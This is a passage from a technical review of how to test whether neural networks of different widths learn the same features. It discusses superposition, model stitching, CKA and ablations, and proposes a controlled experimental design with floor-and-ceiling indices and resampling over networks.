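Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues from theory that features can't be fully universal if superposition explains how networks store them. The argument uses scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of training data. According to the work Katta cites, two models with the same number of parameters perform almost equally well even if one is much wider and shallower than the other.

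Katta compares two models with the same number of parameters, which is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width. Model B is twice as wide as model A, so it has a quarter as many layers. If both perform equally well because they have learned the same features, B must fit these features into half as many units in total. The table illustrates this with 48,000 features. Its last row changes one of Katta's assumptions.

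| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Layers | 24 | 6 |
| Units in total | 24,000 | 12,000 |
| Features per unit, if each feature is in one layer | 2 | 4 |
| Features per unit, if each feature is in every layer | 48 | 24 |

A result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, limits how densely a layer can store features. If each feature is active with probability p, the number of features per unit can be at most about

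1/(−p ln p)

times an unknown constant. Rarer features allow denser storage. Katta reasons that because B stores features twice as densely, its features must be sparser than A's. But how often a feature occurs depends on the data, which are the same for both models. The two models therefore can't have the same features, or superposition can't be the full account of how they store them.

However, the formula gives an upper limit, and Katta treats it as the actual density. With the constant set to 1, the limit is about 22 features per unit if each feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, and about 145 if each is active on 0.1 per cent. Models with 2 and 4 features per unit would both be well below either limit. The contradiction arises only if A already uses more than half its capacity, and SAEs can't be used to find out whether it does, because the researcher chooses how many features an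 SAE lists.

The argument also assumes that each feature occupies only one layer. But a feature can persist through many layers of the residual stream, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that many stable SAE features in GPT-2 had a match in the next layer. If every feature were present in every layer, B would store features half as densely as A instead of twice as densely. Real models are presumably somewhere in between. Katta considers a related possibility, that features are spread across several layers, but notes that storage would then have to grow faster than the number of units.

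Finally, Katta's argument concerns whether A and B have identical sets of features, and equal performance is weak evidence that they do. Two models could differ in many rare features and still have almost the same average error. Even if the argument were sound, A and B could still share most of their features.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) relates superposition to scaling laws differently. In its toy model with strong superposition, the network represents all the features at every width, but their directions overlap. The average squared cosine between two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, so interference falls as the layer gets wider, and the error falls in proportion. The paper reports that four families of open language models follow this pattern. On this account, storing more features in a layer of the same width gradually increases the error instead of becoming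 impossible at some limit.

If this is right, a small language model may have the same features as a large one but separate them less cleanly. Gemma-2-9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions and Gemma-2-2B's has 2,304, so random directions would interfere about 36 per cent less in the larger model. The linear theory of Huang and colleagues predicts instead that narrow networks leave out the rarest features altogether. Their language models represented the features of rare tasks more clearly as they grew larger, which is compatible with both accounts. Failing to find a rare feature in the small model with an SAE wouldn't distinguish between them either, because the SAE could have missed a feature that is present but noisy.

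## Does a shared feature do the same work in both networks?

Two units can respond identically even if only one affects its network's output. Suppose a unit in network X has an exact twin in network Y, but the twin's outgoing weights are all zero. Their correlation is 1, yet removing them changes only X's output. The classifiers that Duzgun and colleagues trained on unexplained residuals have a similar limitation, because they detect information in a layer whether or not the network uses it. To find out whether two networks use a feature in the same way, researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect on the outputs.

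### Joining two networks

Model stitching replaces the lower layers of one network with those of another:

1. Freeze the weights of two trained networks.
2. Keep the lower layers of one network (the sender) and the upper layers of the other (the receiver).
3. Join them with a small connector, which usually computes only weighted sums of the sender's units plus constants. The two layers can have different widths.
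4. Train the connector alone, usually on the original task.
5. Compare the accuracy of the stitched network with the receiver's own. The difference is the stitching penalty.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2015). Their receiver was AlexNet, which had an error of 43 per cent on ImageNet. They trained the senders on ImageNet, the scene dataset Places, or both, and every connector on ImageNet.

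| Layer where the networks join | Error, ImageNet sender | Error, sender trained on both | Error, Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a connector, the error was above 99 per cent, as expected if the order of the units is arbitrary. With a connector, the first two layers were almost interchangeable regardless of the sender's training data, but how interchangeable the fifth layer was depended much more on that data.

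Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, applied the method more widely. Image classifiers that differed only in their seed could be stitched at every layer with a loss of at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy. This held at half, standard and double width, but the two networks in each pair always had the same width. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave a similar result.

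Bansal and colleagues also stitched together networks that differed in training data or width. Lower layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, while lower layers trained on 5,000 made it worse, especially in the middle layers. Likewise, the lower layers of a wide network improved a narrower one, but not the reverse. They conclude that larger networks learn better versions of the same representations.

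The results for width are consistent with a wide network containing the features a narrow one needs, but a difference in accuracy could produce the same asymmetry. If the networks join just before the receiver's final weighted sum, the connector and that sum together form a new linear classifier on the sender's features. A more accurate sender will then usually improve the result, regardless of which features the receiver normally uses.

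Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, found that stitching pairs of equally wide networks worked better as the width increased. This is consistent with the higher CKA between wide networks, but the connector also grows with width. Doubling both widths gives it four times as many weights to compensate for differences between the networks.

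### Why a successful stitch can mislead

Stitching can succeed even when the only direction two networks share is the correct answer, as XOR networks A and B show. A's output layer adds its two hidden units, so a connector that supplies B₁ − 2B₂ as the first unit and 0 as the second gives the correct answer on all four inputs. But A's second unit is normally active on (0, 1), where the connector sets it to 0, and the two hidden layers have a CKA of only 0.04.

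In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found signs of this problem in small image classifiers. They could feed the output of a sender's late layer into a much earlier layer of the receiver and still get high accuracy, although the two layers should have different functions.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, then repeated the test of whether a measure can match a layer to the one at the same depth in a network trained from a different seed. They added a more basic test of whether a measure rates each layer in a single network as most similar to itself. They compared connectors trained on the task with direct matching, which ignores the labels and fits the connector to reproduce the receiver's usual activations. One can score direct matching by the stitched network's accuracy or by how far the connector's output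 remains from those activations.

| Method | Same layer, ResNet-18 | Same layer, Transformer | Same depth across seeds, ResNet-18 | Same depth across seeds, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connector trained on the task | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

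When the connector was trained on the task, a layer often scored as less similar to itself than to some other layer. Balogh and Jelasity attribute this to connectors that produce activations the receiving network would never normally have, but that still lead to the right label.

*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) presents the most direct challenge. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds and another to recognise the background colour. They then trained a connector from the colour network's lower layers to the digit network's upper layers, using images in which each digit always had its own colour. At every layer they tried, the combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

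One experiment replaced the sender with random noise. Each class got a random vector, and each example was its class's vector plus a little more noise. Stitched into an ImageNet network, these examples gave 97 to 100 per cent accuracy at the four deepest of six positions, but below 5 per cent at the two earliest. The network's accuracy on real photographs was 76 per cent. This is not a normal use of stitching, because the connector was trained and tested on noise instead of the receiver's own task. But it shows that a sender can succeed without any visual features if its activations already form one cluster per class.

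### Stricter controls

Restricting the connector to weighted sums limits what it can learn, but Smith and colleagues' connectors already had this restriction. Bansal and colleagues also used an untrained network as the sender and found a high penalty, particularly in later layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using the same comparison to measure how much the connector itself learns.

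However, comparison with an untrained sender doesn't rule out the problem with colours and digits. An untrained sender fails in late layers because its activations don't separate the classes well, whereas the colour network separates them perfectly by the wrong cue. A better control for late layers would be a sender that is equally accurate but known to rely on something else. In the earliest layers, where classes are still mixed together, clusters are less likely to explain a successful stitch, but even untrained senders do relatively well there. A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because training may not have found a connector that works.

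In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) tested a fix that trains the connector on artificial inputs. For each training image, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the sender's lower layers responded to it almost exactly as they do to the image. They trained the connector to match the receiver's own responses to these inputs, then tested the stitched network on ordinary images. If both networks rely on the same cues, an artificial input should affect the receiver much as the original image does. If they don't, the receiver's responses are a poor training target, and the connector learns little that helps on ordinary images.

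One test of this method used a sender network trained on photographs with added coloured pixels that revealed the class. Without the pixels, the sender did little better than chance. Under ordinary stitching, its deep layers still appeared highly similar to those of a normal classifier, even with direct matching. With the artificial inputs, agreement dropped to chance.

This result is good evidence that the method detects different cues, but the method may be too strict, because agreement also fell somewhat between ordinary networks that differed only in their random seed. The artificial inputs start as noise and need not resemble photographs, so two networks could disagree about them and still use the same features on real images. The study also compared networks of equal width. Using the method to compare a narrow network with a wide one would first require measuring, at each width, how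 closely networks that differ only in seed agree, and treating that level as the ceiling.

### The same function with different representations, and the reverse

Stitching tests function, while CKA and unit matching test representation. Braun and colleagues prove that neither determines the other in a two-layer network without ReLUs, which computes

ŷ = W₂W₁x

Two networks can have a CKA of 1 and still use their hidden activations differently, because changing W₂ while keeping W₁ fixed gives a different function but leaves every hidden activation the same. The hidden activations can also change without affecting the output, for example when W₁ is replaced with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q.

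The proof also gives a reason why real networks might agree anyway. Noise in the weights can cause larger errors in one network than in another that computes the same function. For example, a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output computes the same function with weights of 1 and 1 as with weights of 10 and 0.1, because only the product of the weights matters. Noise in the input therefore affects both outputs equally. But if the weights are noisy, with a small variance σ², the expected squared error for an input of 1 is about 2σ² with the first pair of weights and 100σ² with the second.

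In general, the error from noisy weights depends on ‖W₁X‖²_F + ‖W₂‖²_F (for suitably scaled noise), where X contains the training inputs. All solutions that minimise this sum have the same table of similarities between inputs. Solutions that perform well on new data or are robust to noisy inputs need not share a table. Similar representations may therefore result from a preference for weights that are small or robust to noise, and not from the task alone. Training methods such as weight decay encourage this preference.

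Braun and colleagues also used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. The accuracy of the prediction depended more on which kind of solution each network had than on whether the two computed the same function. Layers that also encoded irrelevant aspects of the input predicted simpler layers well, but the simpler layers predicted them poorly. So if a wide network's layer predicted a narrow network's layer well but the reverse prediction was poor, this would not show that the wide network uses any extra information.

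### Sixteen language models

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (May 2026) argued that language models represent problems similarly but reason about them differently. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, though most of the analysis used the 14 smallest. They split each model at the first layer from which a linear classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

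The drop to 0.274 is hard to reconcile with the average CKA of 0.917 that the paper reports elsewhere for deep layers. Untrained models also scored higher than trained ones (0.864 versus 0.612), so much of the agreement may come from the models' design and the shared text.

The paper's causal evidence comes from an ablation in three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on a model's activations to predict whether its answer will be correct.
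2. Remove the directions that this classifier relies on, by projecting the activations onto the directions perpendicular to them.
3. Count how many of the model's answers change, which gives the flip rate.

A classifier trained on one model predicted another model's correctness with 66 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.9 per cent for always choosing the more common outcome. Usama and Chang do not explain how they applied a classifier to a model with a different number of units. The flip rate was only 1.5 per cent, which they take as evidence that the models share this information without using it.

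That first test used the five problems that all 14 models had solved. This gives at most 70 answers, so 1.5 per cent is about one changed answer. A larger test used eight models with 60 to 100 problems each, and 3 to 7 per cent of the answers changed (5.5 per cent on average). But the paper reports no ablation of control directions, so we don't know whether removing arbitrary directions would have changed more or fewer answers.

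The choice of feature is a bigger problem. A direction that predicts whether an answer will be correct may only encode how easy the problem is. A model doesn't need to represent that a sum is easy to add the numbers, so removing this direction could leave the answer unchanged even if all the models reasoned identically. The experiment illustrates how a classifier can find information that the model may not need, but it is weak evidence that the models reason differently.

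### Removing the same feature from both networks

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) comes closer to testing whether two networks use the same information. Grant trained small networks to read a series of tokens and then produce the same number of response tokens. For each network, the method learns a rotation that separates the directions that affect the count from the rest. It then copies the values along those directions from one network into the other. If the first network has counted five tokens and the second three, the second should now produce five. The method makes these swaps in both directions, which matters because an ordinary connector can rely on information that the sender carries but never uses.

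These swaps still depend on rotations trained to make them succeed. In a matched intervention, researchers would take a feature they had already paired across the networks by its activations, remove it from each network, and record how the output changes for every input. The earlier example of a teacher that computes 3σ(x₁) − 2σ(x₂) and its five-unit student shows what to look for.

| Removed from the teacher | Removed from the student | Change in teacher's output | Change in student's output |
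|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | Units 1 and 2 (both copies) | −3σ(x₁) | −3σ(x₁) |
| Unit 1 | Unit 1 only | −3σ(x₁) | −σ(x₁) |
| Unit 2 | Units 1 and 2 (wrong match) | +2σ(x₂) | −3σ(x₁) |
| Nothing | Unit 5 (half of a cancelling pair) | 0 | +4σ(x₁ + x₂) |

If the wider network has several copies of a feature, removing only one makes the feature seem less important than it is. Removing one of two units whose effects cancel makes a surplus unit seem important. The size of an effect is therefore not enough to show that a feature does the same work in both networks, which is a further limitation of the experiments that ablated universal neurons in one model at a time. The comparison needs to show that removing the feature changes both networks' outputs on the same inputs and in the same direction.

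Removing unrelated features from two accurate classifiers could change their outputs in similar ways, because both networks may fail first on the same difficult images. The control features should therefore come from the same layers as the matched features, be active about as often, and have about as large an effect when removed. To show that a matched feature does the same work in both networks, removing it has to change both networks' outputs in the same way, and removing a control feature from either network must not reproduce that change.

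## What experiment would separate shared features from chance alignment?

Each control discussed so far rules out one alternative explanation, so a convincing test needs to combine several of them. The design below uses small image classifiers because it requires dozens of networks.

### Crossing width, seed and data

Take four widths, each double the last (say 64, 128, 256 and 512 units per layer), and keep the depth fixed. Split the training images at random into two halves with no image in common. At every width, train a network from each of eight seeds on each half. This makes 4 × 8 × 2 = 64 networks. Comparing only networks with different seeds leaves four kinds of pair:

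| Widths | Training images | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| same | same half | the seed ceiling |
| same | different halves | sharing that survives a change of images |
| different | same half | sharing across widths |
| different | different halves | sharing across widths without common images |

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, used part of this design. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. They also trained pairs with the same starting weights on separate halves of the images. Changing the starting weights and changing the images reduced similarity by comparable amounts. However, the first group trained on all the images and the second on only half, so the amount of data differed too. Training every network on half the images avoids this problem.

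Halving the data could also make one of the four widths look unusual for a reason that has little to do with its features. Umar and Laio found that agreement dips when a network can only just fit its training set, and this point may depend on width. Repeating the comparison with a quarter of the images would show whether such a dip had affected the result.

The learning rate needs tuning separately at each width, as Ma and colleagues did for one set of networks they trained without muP. Otherwise a wide network might differ from a narrow one just because one of them trained badly. The search should use random seeds kept out of the main comparison and choose the rate by accuracy on held-out images, never by how similar the networks turn out.

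Even well-tuned networks may not be equally accurate, and in Duzgun and colleagues' experiments the narrowest networks were much less accurate than the widest. The experiment should therefore also compare each narrow network with a copy of a wide one saved earlier in training, when its accuracy matched the narrow network's. The earlier copy has had less time to develop features, so this comparison isn't perfect either. But if both comparisons give the same result, a difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain it.

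### Matching on one set of inputs, scoring on another

Choosing the best partner for each unit exploits chance correlations that won't hold on new inputs. The test images should therefore be split into three sets: one for matching features, one for scoring the matches, and one for the matched interventions. The experimenter must also choose which layers to compare, such as those at the same relative depth, before seeing any scores.

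In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) show that a match between networks can hold up well on new images. They compared the final features of ResNet-18 classifiers trained from different seeds and measured each dimension's reliability, which is the share of the differences between images that would reappear after retraining. Without alignment, reliability was 0.003. After they fitted a rotation between the networks on half of the test images, it rose to 0.813 on the other half. Fitting noise can't explain this increase. But the method allows any rotation, so the result supports a shared subspace, not shared units. One would also need to test untrained networks to find out how much of the 0.813 comes from training.

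If the features are individual units, best-partner matching should run in both directions to detect whether one network contains the other's features.

### From floor to ceiling

Every comparison between two widths needs a baseline score from untrained networks of the same widths. Getting this baseline takes almost no extra work, because one can save each network's starting weights before training. For claims about individual units, randomly rotated units provide a second baseline, and the trained networks' score must exceed both.

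As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose narrow and wide networks score 0.55 against each other. Untrained networks of these widths score 0.30, and trained networks of the same width score 0.70. The index is

(cross-width score − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (0.55 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 62.5%

So the similarity between the networks is 62.5 per cent of the way from the floor to the level expected between networks of equal width, which don't fully agree either. Neuroscientists have used similar scales. *Invariant recognition drives neural representations of action sequences* (2016) rescales the similarity between models and brain recordings so that 0 is the chance level and 1 is the agreement between one person and the others. The calibrated score of Gröger and colleagues instead sets 1 at a perfect match. With a threshold of 0.30, a score of 0.55 would become 0.36. This makes the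 effect of width look larger, because it includes differences that a new seed alone would cause.

The index depends on how similarity is measured, so 62.5 per cent isn't the fraction of features that the networks share. If the three scores are correlations, squaring them, as some measures do, changes the index to (0.30 − 0.09)/(0.49 − 0.09), or 53 per cent. Training can also replace the structure that untrained networks share, so the floor isn't a fixed part of the trained score. The index is most useful for comparing pairs of widths under the same measure, and the three original scores should always appear next to it.

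The index also becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to the floor. Suppose the cross-width score is 0.33, the floor 0.30 and the ceiling 0.35. The index is 60 per cent, but if the estimated ceiling were 0.32, it would be 150 per cent. Li and Ni found the same problem when they corrected correlations between two measures of how difficult an image is. Dividing by the estimated reliabilities gave impossible correlations, above 1 in magnitude, in 70 of 100 image classes. They prove that estimating the correlation and the reliabilities from separate seeds does not solve this, and recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero. By the same reasoning, the index is worth calculating only if the ceiling is clearly above the floor.

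### When the two widths have different ceilings

Wide networks are often more similar to each other than narrow ones are. Suppose the cross-width score is still 0.55 and every floor is 0.30, but the ceiling is 0.60 for the narrow networks and 0.80 for the wide ones.

| Ceiling used | Index | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, 0.60 | 83% | Does a wide network match a narrow one as well as another narrow one would? |
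| Wide, 0.80 | 50% | Does a narrow network match a wide one as well as another wide one would? |
| Both, combined | 65% | How alike are the two widths, apart from differences between seeds? |

When a directional measure is used to look for one network's features in another, the ceiling should come from the first network, as it does in the feature span gap.

For a symmetric measure such as CKA, there is an argument for combining the ceilings. Treat each network's table of similarities between inputs as the average table for its width, M, plus deviations that are unrelated between seeds. When one multiplies two networks' tables entry by entry and adds up the results, the deviations cancel on average and only the averages contribute. If S is the cross-width CKA, and Cₙ and C_w are the narrow and wide ceilings, then approximately

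S / √(Cₙ C_w) = ⟨Mₙ, M_w⟩ / (‖Mₙ‖ ‖M_w‖)

Here ⟨ , ⟩ is that sum of products. The right-hand side is the CKA between the two average tables, so the seeds' individual deviations drop out. Kutlu's *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* uses the same kind of correction for captions, dividing the CKA between a vision model and a language model by the square root of the product of their self-similarities. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) also sets the ceiling for agreement between people and models using the square root of a product, since both vary.

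In the earlier example, where the narrow networks are wide ones plus independent noise, the narrow ceiling is 0.64, the wide ceiling is 1 and the cross-width CKA is 0.80. Dividing the CKA by the narrow ceiling gives 125 per cent, while the formula divides it by √(0.64 × 1) and gives a sensible 100 per cent.

The formula has no floor, however. A reasonable extension is to subtract the matching floor F from each score first:

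(S − Fₙ_w) / √((Cₙ − Fₙₙ)(C_w − F_ww))

In the illustration, this is 0.25/√(0.30 × 0.50), or 65 per cent. It reduces to the simple index when the two ceilings are equal and all the floors are equal, but it is a convention and does not follow from the algebra above. Researchers should therefore state which ceiling they used. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) shows how much this can matter, though in a setting other than comparing widths. A vision model's correlation with brain recordings was 51 per cent of the ceiling by one calculation, and 0.456 when the same correlation was corrected for noise.

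### Sixteen networks, not 64 pairs

Training eight networks at each of two widths, with different seeds but the same half of the data, gives 8 × 8 = 64 cross-width pairs. But these pairs come from only 16 networks, each of which appears in eight pairs. If one narrow network learns something unusual, all eight of its scores may be low.

Counting units would exaggerate the sample size even more. Two layers of 1,000 units might provide 1,000 matches, but all the matches come from the same two training runs. Matching more units makes the score for those two networks more precise, but it doesn't show what another run would have learned.

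Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyses data with this structure, such as film ratings, where each rating depends on both a viewer and a film. Applied to networks, the model is

score of narrow network i and wide network j = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall mean, aᵢ and bⱼ are the effects of the two networks, and eᵢⱼ is specific to the pair. If these have variances σ²_A, σ²_B and σ²_E, the variance of the average over all 64 pairs is

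σ²_A/8 + σ²_B/8 + σ²_E/64

Treating the pairs as independent would divide all three variances by about 64. If each effect has a standard deviation of 0.04, the correct standard error is 0.021, but resampling the pairs gives only about 0.008. For an average score of 0.55, the correct 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.51 to 0.59, while resampling the pairs gives 0.53 to 0.57.

Researchers can get a realistic interval by resampling networks:

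1. Draw eight of the narrow networks at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Draw eight wide networks separately in the same way.
2. Average the scores of all cross-width pairs among the drawn networks.
3. Calculate both ceilings from the same draws, leaving out any pair that consists of a network and itself.
4. Recalculate the floors from the untrained versions of the drawn networks.
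5. Calculate the index, and repeat the whole procedure several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

Step 3 matters because about one in eight same-width pairs in a draw will be two copies of the same network, which have a similarity of 1. Including them would raise a ceiling of 0.70 to about 0.74 and lower the index from 62.5 to 57 per cent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also resamples models and omits such pairs. In its 300 simulations with no true association, the 95 per cent interval excluded zero 3 per cent of the time, so the interval was slightly conservative.

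No resampling method is exact for this kind of data. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) describes resampling rows and columns separately as mildly conservative. In the 8-by-8 example, this method gives a standard error of about 0.020, close to the correct 0.021.

If the conclusion should also apply to new images, one has to resample the images as well. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, show that resampling two factors at once counts the measurement noise three times. They correct this by combining three variance estimates:

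2(V_networks + V_images) − V_both

V_networks and V_images come from resampling one factor at a time, and V_both from resampling the two together. (Their own factors are experimental subjects and conditions.)

When the analysis includes both halves of the training data, the two networks that share a width and a seed also share their starting weights, so they should be included in or left out of each draw together. All eight seeds use the same split of the images, so they can't show whether another split would give the same result. At least part of the experiment would be worth repeating with a new split.

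Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating networks as experimental participants. Their ten networks form 45 pairs, but each network belongs to nine of them, so the pairs' similarity scores are not independent. If differences between networks cause most of the variation in these scores, the standard error of the average is about three times what 45 independent scores would give. Training more networks reduces this error much more effectively than adding inputs or units.

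### Planted features, an unrelated task and an intervention

A low cross-width score could mean that the networks differ or that the method can't detect what they share. Planting features known to be shared distinguishes these possibilities. Gröger and colleagues added a shared signal to random activation tables and found that their calibration detected it more often as they made it stronger. This tests the statistics, but not whether the method works on features that networks have learned.

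A more demanding version uses teacher networks with eight hidden units each. Narrow students learn from one teacher and wide students from another, and the two teachers share 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 units. Both kinds of student should be at least four times as wide as their teachers, which was usually enough in *Expand-and-Cluster*. Running the complete analysis on the students shows how the index rises with the true overlap. If teachers that share half their units produced an index of 30 per cent, reading that figure as "less than a third of the features" would be a mistake.

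The negative control uses the same widths and training images, but the narrow and wide networks learn unrelated tasks. For example, each image could show a digit on a background whose colour is chosen at random from ten. Narrow networks learn to name the digit and wide networks the colour, so both tasks have ten classes. The cross-width score should be clearly higher for networks that both learn digits than for this mismatched pair. The mismatched pair will probably still score higher than untrained networks, since some simple detectors may help with both tasks.

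Mehrer and colleagues used a milder control, training networks on separate sets of five object categories. Those tasks are still closely related, because telling cats from dogs and telling horses from deer may require many of the same features.

Finally, a matched intervention removes the same feature from both networks to test whether they use it in the same way. Researchers should intervene only on matches that hold up on the scoring images and measure the effects on the third set of images. Again, 500 interventions on one pair of networks are not 500 independent tests.

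### What each result would mean

| Result | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Cross-width score near the ceilings and well above the floor, for both halves of the data | width makes little difference to the features this measure can detect |
| Cross-width score near the floor, ceilings much higher | each width reliably learns its own features |
| All scores near the floor, planted features detected | seeds differ so much that the effect of width is impossible to isolate |
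| All scores near the floor, planted features not detected | the method is too insensitive |
| Wide networks contain the narrow features, but not the reverse | the wide networks have additional features |
| High score on the same half, low score on different halves | the networks share features of particular training images |
| Score no higher than with an unrelated task | the similarity comes from the images or from training in general |
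| Difference between widths disappears at equal accuracy | the difference reflects how much the networks have learned |
| High score, but unrelated effects when features are removed | the networks share information but use it differently |

These interpretations apply only to the level of sharing that the measure tests. Networks of different widths can score near the floor for single units and near the ceiling for subspaces, as networks C and D show. Running the analysis at both levels would distinguish networks that have learned different features from networks that have learned the same features but arranged them differently.

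Some results will also be harder to interpret than the table suggests. For instance, if the wide networks contain more features only when they are more accurate, the extra features might be the reason for their higher accuracy. Matching the accuracies would then remove the effect that the experiment is supposed to measure. The experiment should therefore compare the networks both at equal accuracy and after full training.

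### How the published designs compare

The table lists the main controls in six published designs. They had different aims, so a missing control isn't necessarily a mistake.

| Study | Widths compared | Seeds | Floor or null | Separate training data | Planted features | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duzgun and colleagues | narrow with wide | 4, with a seed ceiling | untrained networks | no | in a toy task | no |
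| *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* | models of similar size | 2 for each Pythia size | untrained models, shuffled text | not controlled | no | in one model at a time |
| Gurnee and colleagues | same size | 5 | rotated units | no | no | in one model at a time |
| Mehrer and colleagues | same width | 10 | randomly grouped images | yes | no | no |
| Gröger and colleagues | pretrained models of many widths | no seed ceiling | shuffled inputs | not controlled | simulated signal | no |
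| *Expand-and-Cluster* | teacher with wider students | several | known teacher weights | no | yes | no |

Duzgun and colleagues come closest to the complete design. Their study mainly lacks separate training data, a comparison at equal accuracy and a matched intervention. The comparison at equal accuracy would be the easiest to add, because it needs only copies of the wide networks saved partway through training.

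Another test that takes little compute is to match the smallest and largest Pythia models directly, which *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* doesn't do. Two seeds at each size would give four cross-size pairs, but these would come from only four networks, too few for a useful confidence interval. The test could still reveal a very large difference between small and large models, but it couldn't attribute that difference to width because the models also differ in depth.
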